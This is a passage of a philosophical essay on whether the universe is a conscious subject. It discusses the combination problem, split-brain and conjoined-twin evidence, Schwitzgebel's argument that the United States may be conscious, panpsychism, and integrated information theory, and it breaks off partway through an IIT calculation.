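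James's example of the twelve men shows that standing close together isn't enough to make a group conscious of the whole sentence. But men in a row hardly affect one another, so the example leaves open whether some other arrangement would be enough. If each man whispered what he had heard to the next, the whole sentence would end up in the last man's mind. James could fairly ask what sort of connection would make the group conscious of the sentence, rather than just one of its members.

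James allows that bringing the hundred feelings together might, by some "curious physical law", cause a hundred-and-first to appear. But he claims that this feeling would be an entirely new fact, which nobody could deduce from the original hundred. *Against Phenomenal Bonding* describes this as brute emergence.

James's objection is therefore weaker than the ban on nesting. If he is right, people's minds can't *explain* a mind of the universe, but a cosmic subject with Ana and Ben as conscious parts might still exist because of a special law or some other fact about the cosmos.

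Chalmers turns James's point into an argument against the kind of panpsychism that builds human minds out of the minds of particles:

1. If this panpsychism is true, the existence of certain tiny subjects guarantees the existence of a further, larger subject.
2. The existence of some subjects never guarantees the existence of a further subject.
3. So this panpsychism is false.

Goff has defended line 2. The argument for it is that we can conceive of any group of subjects existing, with all their experiences, without any other subjects. If whatever we can conceive in this way is possible, then the group's existence doesn't guarantee that any other subject exists.

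If line 2 is true, the existence of conscious people doesn't guarantee a cosmic subject, so the part-to-whole argument can't establish one. Line 2 is harder for many panpsychists to reject than for physicalists. Chalmers notes that many panpsychists rejected physicalism because they could conceive of a physical world like ours without consciousness, so they can't easily object when someone uses the same method against them. Physicalists already deny that conceiving of such a world shows it is possible, and they can say the same about a group of subjects that doesn't form a larger subject.

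Shani and Williams (2025), in *The incoherence challenge for subject combination*, distinguish two versions of the combination problem for panpsychism. On the first, which they call the no-necessitation view, facts about small minds don't imply facts about large ones. The second, the incoherence charge, is the stronger claim that small experiences can be shown to be incapable of combining into larger ones. Even a successful demonstration of this wouldn't show that one conscious being can't be part of another, because a conscious whole could have conscious parts without its experience being made of theirs.

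James later applied his objection to the universe. Many idealist philosophers of his time believed in "the absolute", a universal mind that includes all others. In *The Compounding of Consciousness*, a lecture published in 1909, James recalls his view that 26 awarenesses of single letters don't add up to an awareness of the whole alphabet, because that is a separate, twenty-seventh awareness. If so, a universal mind would be a further mind in addition to ours, whereas the idealists said it *was* our minds, taken together.

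He also had a more specific objection. An experience is exactly as it feels. We have doubts, but the absolute can't have any, because it knows the answer to every question. So our experiences can't be part of the absolute's experience.

The distinction between additive and systemic properties helps the idealist here. When Ana wonders whether the last bus has gone, her wondering feels a certain way to her. Her ignorance is systemic, because it depends on everything else she knows. A larger subject could perhaps have the feeling of wondering without being ignorant. But it is doubtful that wondering would feel the same to a subject that also knew whether the bus had gone.

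James saw three ways out. He could bring back souls to do the combining, give up the ordinary logic of identity, or accept that life is irrational. After years of struggling with the problem, and encouraged by the French philosopher Henri Bergson, he gave up the logic. In a passage reprinted in *Introduction to William James*, he calls his old objection "unfounded in principle". He had changed his mind about logic, but he never found a way for minds to combine that his earlier self would have accepted.

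### Can two subjects share an experience?

Roelofs tries to show that minds can combine without giving up any principle of logic. The main obstacle is the privacy of experience. Ana may have a headache just like Ben's, but she can't have *his*. The philosopher Barry Dainton generalises this into what he calls the Exclusivity Principle, that an experience belongs to only one subject at a time.

Roelofs (2016), in *The unity of consciousness, within subjects and between subjects*, sets out an argument from this principle that seems to show that experiences can't be unified across different subjects. To apply it to the universe, suppose that Ana hears a radio, Ben tastes coffee, and a cosmic subject has those same two experiences together. By the Exclusivity Principle, each experience has only one subject, so the cosmic subject is both Ana and Ben. It follows that Ana is Ben, which is false.

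Someone who believes in a cosmic subject could avoid this by saying that the universe has its own experiences and none of ours. Defenders of inherited consciousness can't give that reply, because they claim that the universe has our experiences.

Roelofs instead rejects the unrestricted Exclusivity Principle. In his easy case, a person and that person's brain have the very same headache. Our evidence for privacy comes from people like Ana and Ben, who have no parts in common. Roelofs suggests that experiences can probably be unified across subjects only if the subjects share a part or one is part of the other. On this view, the experiences of separate people are still private.

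This reply is reasonable, since nobody has checked whether a person and their brain can share a headache. It also allows that the universe might share our experiences, since it overlaps with everyone. But overlap may be necessary for sharing experiences without being sufficient. You overlap with the object made up of your left ear and Neptune, and hardly anyone would expect that object to share your experiences.

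One of two other objections Roelofs considers is that experiences affect each other. Coffee tastes different when you are also eating chocolate, so it seems nobody could experience that exact taste without also tasting the chocolate. Roelofs thinks this is an equivocation. The taste of coffee might be connected to the taste of chocolate, and different because of it, even if some smaller subject experienced only the taste of coffee.

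The remaining objection is that we can't imagine having an experience that is unified with one we don't have. Roelofs compares having such an experience to looking at a solid object. You see only the front of a mug, but you also have a sense of its back as present. An experience could similarly include a sense of other experiences that its subject lacks.

The comparison makes sharing easier to understand, but it also raises a problem for the idea of a cosmic subject. If Ana's experiences belonged to a larger whole that included Ben's, we might expect hers to contain some hint of the rest, and most people's experiences don't obviously contain one. The hint may be too faint to notice, but then it isn't evidence that the larger whole exists.

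Hedda Hassel Mørch has examined the more general case of overlapping consciousness, in which two subjects share some but not all of their experiences. The shared experiences must be the very same ones, not just similar ones. For example, one subject might experience a colour, a smell and an emotion, while another shares the experiences of the colour and smell but not the emotion. She argues that several theories support or imply overlap, including functionalism, since a system and a large part of it might both perform the functions that consciousness requires.

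Mørch has also worked on a form of panpsychism that avoids sharing. On this fusion view, which William Seager also defends, conscious particles that come together in the right way blend into one larger mind and lose their own. Small minds could then produce a large one without any nesting. But if human minds had already fused into a cosmic mind, no separate human minds would remain, and Ana's migraine shows that she still has one.

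### Split brains

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, a bundle of roughly 200 million nerve fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. In the 1960s Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began testing patients after this operation. In these tests, the patient stares at a dot while words flash briefly on either side of it. Whatever appears on the left goes to the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand but in most people can't speak. If "key" appears on the left and "ring" on the right, a typical patient says "ring", while the left hand feels behind a screen and picks out a key.

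This looks like two minds in one patient, one of which saw "key" and the other "ring". If the whole patient is also conscious and shares the experiences of both, then two conscious beings would be part of a third.

Yair Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, challenged the textbook account. They showed stimuli across the whole visual field to two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut of the corpus callosum. Whether they answered with the left hand, with the right hand or in words, the patients could report whether a stimulus was there and identify its location, orientation and shape well above chance. On the textbook account, they should have been able to report stimuli on the left only with the left hand. However, they couldn't compare a stimulus on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation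 divides perception but leaves one conscious subject.

Two patients aren't many, and there are other explanations. Lukas Volz and colleagues (2018) argued in *Unifying control over the body* that one hemisphere can pick up cues from movements the other causes, and that each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side. Two minds might therefore behave like one. Edward de Haan and colleagues (2020), who disagree among themselves about the answer, concluded in their review *Split-Brain: What We Know Now and Why This is Important for Understanding Consciousness* that there isn't yet enough evidence to say whether a split brain contains one consciousness or two.

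More recently, Tyler Santander and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, scanned six adults who had undergone this kind of surgery. After a complete cut, activity in the two hemispheres was much less coordinated than usual. Leaving about a centimetre of fibres intact was enough to keep it close to normal. The scans measured coordination between brain regions, so it remains an open question whether a single experience goes with it.

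Even if a split brain contains two minds, the patient needn't be a third subject that includes them. Elizabeth Schechter, in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* (2018), argues that a split-brain patient has two minds but is still one person. One could also hold that there are only two subjects, which take turns speaking for the patient. The patient is a subject with subjects as parts only if the whole patient also has experiences.

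A more drastic operation provides a better argument for nesting. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere, and patients can remain conscious with the other one. If consciousness depends only on what goes on inside a thing, and the remaining hemisphere works much as it did before, then it was already conscious when it was part of a larger conscious brain. Half of your brain may likewise be conscious now. But a hemisphere may work differently when it is connected to the other, or Sider may be right that consciousness depends partly on a thing's surroundings. Dissociative identity disorder raises related questions, and some philosophers use it as a model for how a cosmic mind might divide.

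### The Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, are joined at the head. A bridge of tissue connects their brains at the thalamus, a structure that relays signals from the senses. Susan Dominus reports in *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* (2011) that when the girls were two, their neurosurgeon covered Krista's eyes and attached electrodes to her scalp. When a strobe light flashed in Tatiana's eyes, the visual area of Krista's brain responded strongly. The test gave the same result when the twins' roles were reversed.

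Dominus also writes that Krista liked ketchup but Tatiana didn't. The family discovered that when Krista ate some, Tatiana tried to scrape it off her own tongue. According to later reports, Tatiana can see through both of Krista's eyes, while Krista can see through only one of Tatiana's.

These findings are good evidence that sensory signals pass from one brain to the other, but they don't settle whether the twins *share* an experience in Roelofs's sense. The ketchup might cause one taste in Krista and a separate, similar taste in Tatiana. A strobe test can't distinguish between two similar experiences and a single shared one.

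Tom Cochrane, in *A Case of Shared Consciousness* (2021), agrees that practical tests can't settle the matter directly, but argues that sharing is likely because the brain processes particular contents in particular places. If the activity responsible for a taste happens in one place, and both girls have access to it, it is simpler to say that there is one taste with two subjects. The argument is plausible but assumes that we should count experiences by the brain processes responsible for them. If we count by subjects instead, there are two tastes. Bayne, for instance, in *Phenomenal Unity*, distinguishes experiences partly by whose they are, and doubts that we should count them by the brain processes that support them.

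If Cochrane is right, the Exclusivity Principle is false, which removes one obstacle to inherited consciousness. But the twins would be a case of overlap, not nesting, since neither girl is part of the other. Nesting would require the pair to be a further subject, and there is no sign of one. The girls have different tastes in food, and Dominus writes that each often said "I" but that she never heard either say "we".

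The parts of the universe are much less closely connected than the brains in these cases. Living tissue carries signals between the twins' brains in a fraction of a second, yet the twins still seem to be two people. Split-brain patients have lost one bundle of fibres, and that is enough to stop them comparing two shapes. Ana and Ben have no such bundle between them, and a signal from the Andromeda galaxy takes about two and a half million years to reach either of them. If experiences need fast, detailed connections to be unified, the universe as a whole has no unified experience. The bare kind of togetherness that Roelofs considers might not need such connections, but evidence from patients has no bearing on it.

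## What physicalism implies about large systems

Physicalists hold that the physical facts fix the mental facts, a relation philosophers call supervenience. On this view, if Ana has a migraine, a particle-for-particle copy of our universe would contain a second Ana with a migraine just like hers.

Physicalists can agree on all the physical facts and still disagree about which things are conscious. One may think that consciousness requires language, so dogs and babies aren't conscious. Another may think that everything with a nervous system is conscious, and a third may think that countries are too. Supervenience also sets no minimum or maximum size for a mind.

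To judge whether a large system is conscious, physicalists need a theory of which physical arrangements produce consciousness. A common starting point is that a thing's conscious states depend on its functional organisation, meaning how its parts affect one another and how the whole responds to its surroundings. François Kammerer (2015) starts from this view in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*. He notes that most versions of materialism imply it, but that it doesn't imply materialism, since the dualist Chalmers also accepts it. So physicalist arguments for very large minds usually rely on the functional view rather than on physicalism itself, and some dualists could use the same arguments.

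### Where a mind is and whose mind it is

If the mind is in the brain and the brain is in the universe, then the mind is in the universe, but it doesn't follow that the mind belongs to the universe. Anything in a place is also in every larger place that contains it. So if Ana's migraine is a process in her brain, it is also in her kitchen, her street and the Milky Way, but her kitchen doesn't have a migraine.

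Unlike Ana in her kitchen, a brain is part of the universe, but that isn't enough to show that the universe is conscious. When a skin cell on Ana's elbow divides in two, Ana doesn't divide in two, even though the cell is part of her. But when her lungs draw in air, Ana breathes. Her lungs supply the rest of her with oxygen, so what they do is part of how she works.

Kammerer suggests in a footnote that something belongs to a system's functional organisation only if it makes a lasting contribution to what the system can do. A surgeon's operation can change how your brain works without being part of how it works. Kammerer then imagines that clever microscopic organisms in your brain make you talk about a theorem too complex for any normal human to understand. If they rewire you once, so that you can go on discussing the theorem without them, he accepts that you have conscious thoughts about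 it. If they have to keep intervening, he denies that you do, and holds that the organisms are doing the thinking inside your head.

A brain makes a lasting contribution to how a human being works but contributes almost nothing to how the universe works. If every brain stopped tomorrow, the stars would keep burning. By this test, the thinking that brains do is not something the universe does.

Even if a conscious part controls the whole, that wouldn't show that the whole has a further mind. In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel (2016) gives the example of a driver whose decisions steer a car for an entire journey. Presumably the car and driver together don't have a second mind.

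Some physicalists think that consciousness depends on the body and its surroundings as well as the brain. Even if they're right, the mind still belongs to the person, not to the larger system that includes the surroundings. Similarly, Ana is an aunt because her sister had a baby, but neither the baby nor the object made up of Ana, her sister and the baby is an aunt.

### A conscious country

A better physicalist argument for large minds looks at how the large thing itself behaves, instead of looking for small minds inside it. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that materialists should take seriously the idea that a country has experiences in addition to those of its residents. By "the United States" he means a concrete thing, spread across a continent, with people among its parts. In outline, the argument is:

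1. Rabbits are conscious.
2. Aliens who behaved much like us would be conscious, even if they had no neurons and their parts were scattered.
3. The best explanation a materialist can give of lines 1 and 2 is that consciousness comes from sophisticated information processing and flexible, goal-directed responses to the environment.
4. The United States has these features to at least the same degree as a rabbit.
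5. So the United States is probably conscious.

Schwitzgebel supports line 2 with two imaginary species. Sirian supersquids live in an alien ocean and are as intelligent as humans. Most of a supersquid's brain is in its thousand tentacles, which exchange signals by light, and it can detach the tentacles and send them off to hunt. The signals travel so fast that this barely disturbs its thinking. Supersquids report a single stream of experience and write philosophy about it. He thinks that denying they are conscious because they come in pieces would be a prejudice, which he calls contiguism.

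Schwitzgebel imagines Antarean antheads, which look like woolly mammoths and converse well but take about ten times as long as we do to think. Their heads and humps contain ten million tiny insects instead of neurons. The antheads admire Shakespeare's plays, though no single insect knows who he was. Schwitzgebel thinks that if an anthead talks, votes and falls in love, a materialist has no good reason to say that it feels nothing.

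Less intelligent versions of these aliens connect line 2 with line 1. A squidbit is a spatially scattered animal about as clever as a rabbit. Suppose that over many generations its limbs become more independent, until the central body does little but produce new limbs, like a queen in an ant colony. The limbs then start living inside a brainless, mobile hive that looks like a mammoth. Schwitzgebel asks where in this series an individual animal becomes a group, and there is no obvious point at which it does.

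He then describes the United States as a planet-sized alien might see it. It imports bananas, watches for asteroids and moves its army around mountains instead of into them. It counts its own people through the Census Bureau and announces its views through the State Department. It also does something like reproducing by splitting, since it began as part of Great Britain.

Schwitzgebel also estimates how much information people in the United States exchange. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in total. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and a human eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. Multiplying these gives 3 × 10¹⁶. Much of what people see results from what other people do. If just one part in 300 of this visual stimulation counts as communication between people, the total is again 10¹⁴.

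The estimate is generous, because only about a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Counting fibres instead of cells reduces the total to 10¹². But Schwitzgebel doesn't need an exact match, since a mouse can be conscious with fewer than 10⁸ neurons. He also accepts that quantity isn't enough for consciousness, because an enormous computer download presumably feels nothing. His argument depends much more on the country's coordinated behaviour.

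### Block's nation of China

Ned Block used a similar case in 1978 to attack functionalism. He imagined giving everyone in China a two-way radio and a few simple rules about when to send signals. Together they would operate an artificial body, and for an hour their network would have the functional organisation of a human mind. Functionalists seem committed to saying the network would be conscious. Block thought that absurd and took it as evidence that consciousness requires more than functional organisation.

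The Chinese network would copy a human mind much more closely than the United States does, but it is an artificial arrangement that nobody has set up. The United States exists and has a long history of interacting with its surroundings, which some philosophers think a system needs before its internal states can mean anything. Other philosophers had already accepted that an imaginary group could be conscious. D. H. M. Brooks, for example, described a "Brain City" whose people mimic all the neurons of a brain. Schwitzgebel notes that Brooks and the others did not extend this claim to any group that exists.

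Schwitzgebel answers Block by asking what neurons have that a network of people with radios lacks. If Block replies only that a conscious radio network sounds absurd, he is relying on common sense, which also suggests that intelligent Martians without neurons would be conscious. So Block needs to name a feature that neurons and Martian biology share and the network lacks. This is a fair demand, but failing to meet it wouldn't show that no such feature exists, just as people could tell that some berries were poisonous long before they knew what those berries had in common.

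### Replies to Schwitzgebel

Materialists can avoid the conclusion by rejecting line 1 or line 2. They could say that nobody is conscious, that only creatures with language are, or that only creatures with neurons are. Schwitzgebel considers each of these views at least as strange as a conscious country, and he points out that the language requirement might not exclude the United States, because it issues threats and apologies.

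Most of Schwitzgebel's critics attack the later steps instead. Andy Clark has argued that human consciousness depends on very fast, high-capacity coordination among neurons, which a country doesn't have. Schwitzgebel replies that if every possible mind needed this, planet-sized aliens whose internal signals took hours would be unconscious, however intelligently they behaved. His reply makes it doubtful that all minds need speed, but a materialist who is unsure whether the slow aliens are conscious can be equally unsure about the country.

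Fred Dretske objected in correspondence that the United States' representations depend on the conscious states of others, much as a column of mercury represents the temperature only because we use it as a thermometer. Schwitzgebel answers that Americans are parts of the country, not outside users of it.

Chalmers suggested, without endorsing it, that the United States is clever mainly because its individual members are clever, and only slightly because of how they interact. An analogy is an anthead run by two little people in its hump who talk to each other. It would be reasonable to say that the anthead contains two minds and no third one. Schwitzgebel thinks the analogy is weak, because the country has hundreds of millions of members who exchange vast amounts of information. Specialised subsystems may also do most of the processing in an ordinary brain, he adds. A rabbit's visual system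 detects a snake and passes the result to the rest of the animal, but that is no reason to think the rabbit is unconscious.

Kammerer keeps Chalmers's idea but avoids this answer. Under his principle, mentioned in the last section, a whole is not conscious if it behaves like a conscious thing only because its parts consciously think about it. This allows a rabbit to be conscious, since the subsystems in its brain have no conscious thoughts about the rabbit. It also allows an anthead to be conscious, since its insects don't think about the anthead. But it rules out the United States, which could do very little if nobody in it had ever thought about the country.

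Kammerer supports the principle with a more general one, that we shouldn't credit a thing with a mind if the minds of other subjects already explain its behaviour. This is why we don't think a puppet is conscious, however lifelike its movements are.

In his 2016 reply, Schwitzgebel invents a man called Leo, who manages video feeds from an ocean trench for a conscious group. On Monday, Leo doesn't know that the group is conscious. On Tuesday he finds out, but works as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops, and only the thought that the group would lose part of its sight keeps him going. On Thursday he feels better and no longer needs the thought. Kammerer's principle applies only when a member's contribution requires a thought about the group. The principle therefore seems to imply that the group goes blind in Leo's part of the trench on Wednesday and recovers on Thursday,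 although the video feeds never changed.

Kammerer could avoid this by saying that Leo's thought wasn't required, since someone else could have done the job without it. But by such a strict standard, almost no conscious thought is required for anything, so the principle would exclude nothing.

Schwitzgebel also doubts that explanations in terms of individual minds are always simpler. Suppose an army landed on a certain beach because it offered the clearest route to the capital. Explaining the landing through the motives of every general, sergeant and private would take far longer. This is a good point about convenience, but it doesn't answer the puppet example, since we might say that a puppet is sulking because that is the quickest way to describe the play, even though the puppet has no feelings.

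Kammerer's principle also allows other groups to be conscious, provided their organisation doesn't depend on members who think about the group. Schwitzgebel says this is close to what he wanted, because he chose the United States only as the most promising example.

When Schwitzgebel emailed prominent materialist philosophers, about half of those who answered didn't rule out a conscious United States, as he reports in *An Objection to Group Consciousness Suggested by David Chalmers* (2014). In *New Paper in Draft* (2012), he leaves readers free to accept that the United States is conscious, to reject materialism because it leads to that conclusion, to look for a theory that avoids it, or to distrust this style of metaphysics.

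### From a country to the universe

If we replace the United States with the universe, lines 1 and 2 stay the same and only line 4 fails. If scattered aliens can be conscious, the distance between galaxies doesn't by itself disqualify the universe.

In a later essay, *Consciousness, cosmology, and the collapse of common sense*, Schwitzgebel lists what materialists tend to find special about brains. Brains process huge amounts of information, guide responses to external opportunities and threats, and represent themselves and the world, all within physical and social surroundings that give these processes meaning. The United States has something like each of these features, but the universe has no outside, so it can't have threats to avoid or neighbours to negotiate with.

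The universe also shows no sign of having goals. An army that wants to reach a city will find another road if a bridge is down. Galaxies drift apart, but when something blocks them, they don't find another way to a destination.

The universe contains every representation, including astronomers' maps of the galaxies. But these maps don't guide what the universe does, the way census results affect what a government does next. The universe also contains all information processing, but so would a warehouse full of unconnected computers if nothing else existed, and such a warehouse is a poor candidate for a single mind.

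Schwitzgebel's argument weakens for systems much smaller than the universe. He notes that the United States does a great deal as a unit, but the United States, Germany and South Africa together don't, and perhaps humanity as a whole doesn't either. So adding more people or territory to a system can weaken the case that it is conscious.

The philosopher Paul Churchland's account of life gives a similar result. As Schwitzgebel reports, Churchland counts something as living if it uses its existing order and the energy flowing through it to maintain or increase that order. Beehives, cities and the Earth's biosphere qualify. Churchland treats consciousness as a more sophisticated version of the same thing. The biosphere takes in sunlight and gives off heat, but the universe has nothing outside it to supply energy.

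A defender could object that minds don't need an environment. A dreaming person hardly responds to the bedroom, and some materialists would say that a brain floating alone in an otherwise empty universe could have experiences. All the matter in that universe would be a brain, so in that sense the universe would be conscious. This is a good objection to any rule that conscious things must have surroundings, and it shows that physicalism doesn't make a conscious universe impossible. But the lone brain would be conscious because of its internal organisation. Our universe contains brains but isn't organised like one, so the example gives no reason to think it is conscious.

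### Many alien minds

Even if the universe isn't conscious, conscious beings may be spread widely through it and may differ greatly from us. In a 2026 working paper, *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Jeremy Pober and Schwitzgebel assume physicalism and argue as follows:

1. The universe contains, at some time or other, at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species.
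2. These species differ substantially in their substrates, the physical materials that make them up.
3. Some of the species with substantially different substrates are conscious.
4. So consciousness is possible in substantially different substrates.

They use "behavioural sophistication" to mean complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation. Their figure of a thousand such species is cautious. The observable universe has about a trillion galaxies, so this is one species per billion galaxies. In a survey they cite, the median scientific estimate was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy over the galaxy's lifetime.

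Pober and Schwitzgebel use chemistry to support line 2. Life on Earth builds its proteins from twenty amino acids, but about 10⁵⁴ different sets are possible with the same chemical elements, and researchers have found thousands of others that perform well by some of the same measures. Life in sulphuric acid might use silicon much more than we do. Their argument doesn't require silicon to replace carbon as the backbone of large molecules, which they accept it probably couldn't do.

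Line 3 rests on what Pober and Schwitzgebel call the Copernican Principle of Consciousness. Astronomers assume, unless they find evidence otherwise, that the Earth doesn't have a specially favoured place in the cosmos. Pober and Schwitzgebel likewise assume by default that our minds aren't specially favoured among those of behaviourally sophisticated beings. We would be strikingly lucky to be conscious if only 2 per cent of such species were, and less lucky if 20 per cent were. At 20 per cent, at least 200 of the thousand species would be conscious, and they think it unlikely that all 200 would share our chemistry.

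A critic could reply that only conscious beings can wonder whether they are conscious, so everyone who asks will find that they are, even if 999 of the thousand species feel nothing. This weakens the argument from luck but not the other reason, which is that a division between conscious and unconscious species should go with some important difference in what they can do, and a difference in amino acids needn't produce one.

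If the argument works, it greatly strengthens the case that the universe contains consciousness, because it makes minds far from Earth likely. It doesn't support the claim that the universe is itself a conscious subject. Many separate minds don't amount to one large mind, and species in distant galaxies interact much less than the residents of a country do. Pober and Schwitzgebel also restrict the Copernican principle to things with sophisticated behaviour. They explicitly exclude rocks, and the same standard excludes the universe itself.

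### Could any material mean every material?

Scientific American credits the neuroscientist Christof Koch's 2012 book *Consciousness* with a much shorter argument for a conscious cosmos. The argument is that if consciousness is real and doesn't depend on any particular material, we can easily infer that the whole cosmos is "suffused with sentience". Philosophers call this lack of dependence on a particular material "substrate independence".

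Even if consciousness could exist in any material, it doesn't follow that everything is conscious, because the material may also need the right organisation. Chess pieces can be made of wood, ivory or frozen butter, but most wood isn't a chess set. Pober and Schwitzgebel prefer to call consciousness substrate *flexible* rather than fully substrate independent, since some materials may not work, just as nobody can make a cup out of air. They also assume that a lump of granite can't be conscious.

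The quick argument needs panpsychism, or something close to it, as an unstated premise. According to a review in the Santa Barbara Independent (2013), Koch's book supports panpsychism as probably the best explanation of how consciousness arises. Readers who share that view will find the step easy, but substrate independence adds little for them.

Koch's later work also shows that "suffused with sentience" needn't mean that the cosmos has a mind. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) say that, under integrated information theory, some very simple systems may be conscious but heaps of sand and groups of individuals are not. The neuroscientist Steven Rose, reviewing Koch's 2019 book *The Feeling of Life Itself* for Times Higher Education, summarizes its position as the view that atoms may be conscious but galaxies apparently are not.

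### Strawson's real physicalism

Galen Strawson thinks physicalists should be panpsychists already. He argued in *Realistic Monism* (2006) that physicalism, properly understood, entails panpsychism:

1. Everything concrete is physical.
2. Experience is real and concrete.
3. So experience is physical.
4. Physical things consist entirely of basic physical ingredients.
5. Experience can't arise from ingredients that are wholly without experience.
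6. So at least some of the basic ingredients have experience.

The argument implies that some basic ingredients have experience. Strawson adds that it would be odd if they were so different from the rest, so he accepts panpsychism, the view that all of them have experience.

Few physicalists reject line 2. Strawson has called the denial of conscious experience the strangest thing in the history of human thought.

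The dispute is mainly about line 5. A single water molecule isn't liquid, but many together are, so things can have properties their ingredients lack. Strawson replies that liquidity is easy to understand once we know how molecules slide past one another. Facts about shape, size and movement explain another fact of the same general sort. He thinks nothing comparable could explain how things with no experience at all produce a toothache, and that it would be a kind of miracle if they did.

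The physicist Sean Carroll disagrees. At a workshop on panpsychism described in Scientific American, he compared consciousness with the pressure and temperature of a gas. We use one vocabulary for molecules and another for the gas as a whole, and how they fit together is no great mystery. Strawson could answer that pressure is another easy case, because it is just molecules hitting a surface. The comparison shows that new properties can appear at larger scales, but not that experience is one of them. Other physicalists accept that the connection between brains and experience will always *seem* mysterious, because they think we have two very different ways of thinking about the same thing.

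The neuroscientist Anil Seth objects that calling consciousness fundamental doesn't explain why blue looks the way it does, or why people lose consciousness in dreamless sleep, under anaesthetic and in a coma. An anaesthetised patient has almost the same particles as before. A panpsychist can reply that the particles still have tiny experiences and only the patient has stopped having any. But then the patient's consciousness depends on how the particles work together, so panpsychists need a theory of organisation just as other physicalists do.

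Strawson also uses "physical" in an unusual way. Many physicalists take it to imply that the world's basic ingredients have no mental features. Strawson uses it only to mean whatever the concrete world consists of, and he thinks physics describes how those ingredients behave but not everything about what they are like. His physicalism is therefore compatible with panpsychism, but it doesn't imply panpsychism without line 5.

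Even if every premise is true, the argument attributes experience only to basic ingredients such as electrons, not to the universe. Adding Roelofs's Experience Inheritance, the premise that every whole has the bare experiences of its parts, would give the universe only inherited consciousness. A cosmic subject would also need something to unite those experiences, and explaining such unity is a problem even for two people in the same room.

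### When there is no hidden answer

All these arguments assume that the question "Is it conscious?" always has an answer, even if nobody can find it. Some physicalists doubt this. They think "conscious" is a high-level word, like "town", which we apply to complicated arrangements of simpler things. A settlement with a church, a shop and ninety houses may be a borderline case of a town. Someone who knows every fact about its buildings and people isn't missing a further fact about whether it is really a town. The philosopher David Papineau has defended a view of this kind.

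On this view, a snail might be a borderline case. Even if researchers knew everything about its nerves and behaviour, the question of whether it is conscious might still have no answer. This differs from ordinary ignorance, such as not knowing how many hairs Julius Caesar had on the day he died, because in that case there was a definite number.

The view that consciousness has no sharp boundary fits physicalism well, because the physical differences between a newborn baby and an embryo, or between a squidbit and an ant colony, come in very small steps. Schwitzgebel points out that integrated information theory seems to require a sharp boundary, with the odd consequence that in a large enough election a single extra ballot could end the consciousness of every voter without changing how anyone behaves.

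The main difficulty for the view is that many people find borderline consciousness impossible to imagine. Someone coming round from an anaesthetic may have very faint and confused experiences, but a faint experience is still an experience. It seems that either there is something it is like to be the patient or there isn't. A physicalist can reply that failing to imagine a borderline case doesn't show that there are none. We might be trying to imagine it from the inside, which means imagining an experience, so we end up imagining a definite case of consciousness. The reply is reasonable, but it gives no positive idea of what a borderline case would be.

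If the view is right, there may be no further fact to discover that would answer Schwitzgebel's question of whether the United States is conscious. Daniel Dennett took a similar position in correspondence with him, saying that calling the country conscious was more misleading than false because its behaviour and organisation are so unlike a person's. Schwitzgebel replied that we can call the country angry without assuming that its anger feels like ours. If there is no further fact, they are arguing about which description is more useful.

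The universe is a different case, because a vague word can still clearly fail to apply to something. Nobody can say exactly how many houses make a town, but a lighthouse on an empty island isn't one. The United States at least reacts to events, pursues aims and keeps track of itself. The universe as a whole does none of this, so on a functional view it is closer to a clear case of something that isn't conscious than to a borderline one. Containing conscious people doesn't make it borderline either, because a whole needn't share its parts' properties, even slightly.

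## Whether the universe is organised as theories of consciousness require

Scientific theories of consciousness try to explain why only some brain activity comes with experience. The cerebellum has several times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex, yet it seems to contribute nothing to consciousness, and the cortex stays active even in dreamless sleep. Most theories therefore look for a particular kind of organisation rather than a large amount of activity, and we can check whether the universe is organised that way.

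### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, is the theory with the clearest implications for the universe. Its supporters intend it to apply to anything physical. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues set out the current version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022). They begin with features they think every experience has. For example, an experience is a single whole, so you don't see the left half of a room in one experience and the right half in another. It is also definite, in that it includes the room in front of you but not the wall behind your head. IIT requires the physical basis of an experience to have matching features, which it describes in terms of causes and effects.

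Irreducibility is the feature that matches wholeness. To test for it, you divide a system into parts and, in the calculation, replace the signals between them with random noise. You then calculate how much less you can infer about the system's past and future from its present state. You repeat this for every possible division and keep the result for the one that makes the least difference, after adjusting for how many connections each division cuts. That result is the system's integrated information, written φₛ. If some division makes no difference, φₛ is zero and the parts don't form a single system. For example, a camera that sends signals to a screen and gets none back doesn't form one system with the screen, because influence has to run both ways.

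A separate measure, Φ with a capital letter, adds up all the cause-and-effect relations within a system that has already qualified as conscious, and it corresponds to the amount of experience. In one example, six units form a ring in which each copies the one before. The ring has a fairly high φₛ of 1.74, but its Φ is only 7.65, compared with 6,747 for six units with a richer pattern of connections.

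Many overlapping systems can have some integrated information, so IIT adds an exclusion rule. Among systems that overlap, only the one with the highest φₛ, called a complex, is conscious. Albantakis and colleagues describe a pair of units with a φₛ of 0.17. Adding a third unit gives a system with a φₛ of 0.13. The trio is integrated, but it has no experience because its φₛ is lower than the pair's.

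### Two pairs and a weak link

*System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that works well as a model of two brains. It has four units, A, B, C and D, each of which is on or off. At every step, each unit usually takes the state favoured by a weighted vote of all four units' last states. For A, B's state has a weight of 0.4, A's own has 0.3, and C's and D's have only 0.15 each. The other units' weights follow the same pattern, so A and B form one close pair, and C and D another.

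When all four units are off, each has a 95.3 per cent chance of staying off at the next step. The cut with the least effect separates A and B from C and D. If noise replaces the signals from C and D to A, A's chance of staying off falls to 87.6 per cent. Splitting a pair has a larger effect. If noise instead replaces B's signal to A, that chance falls to 79.9 per cent.

The formula for a cut, looking backwards in time, is

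φ = p × log₂(q / q′)

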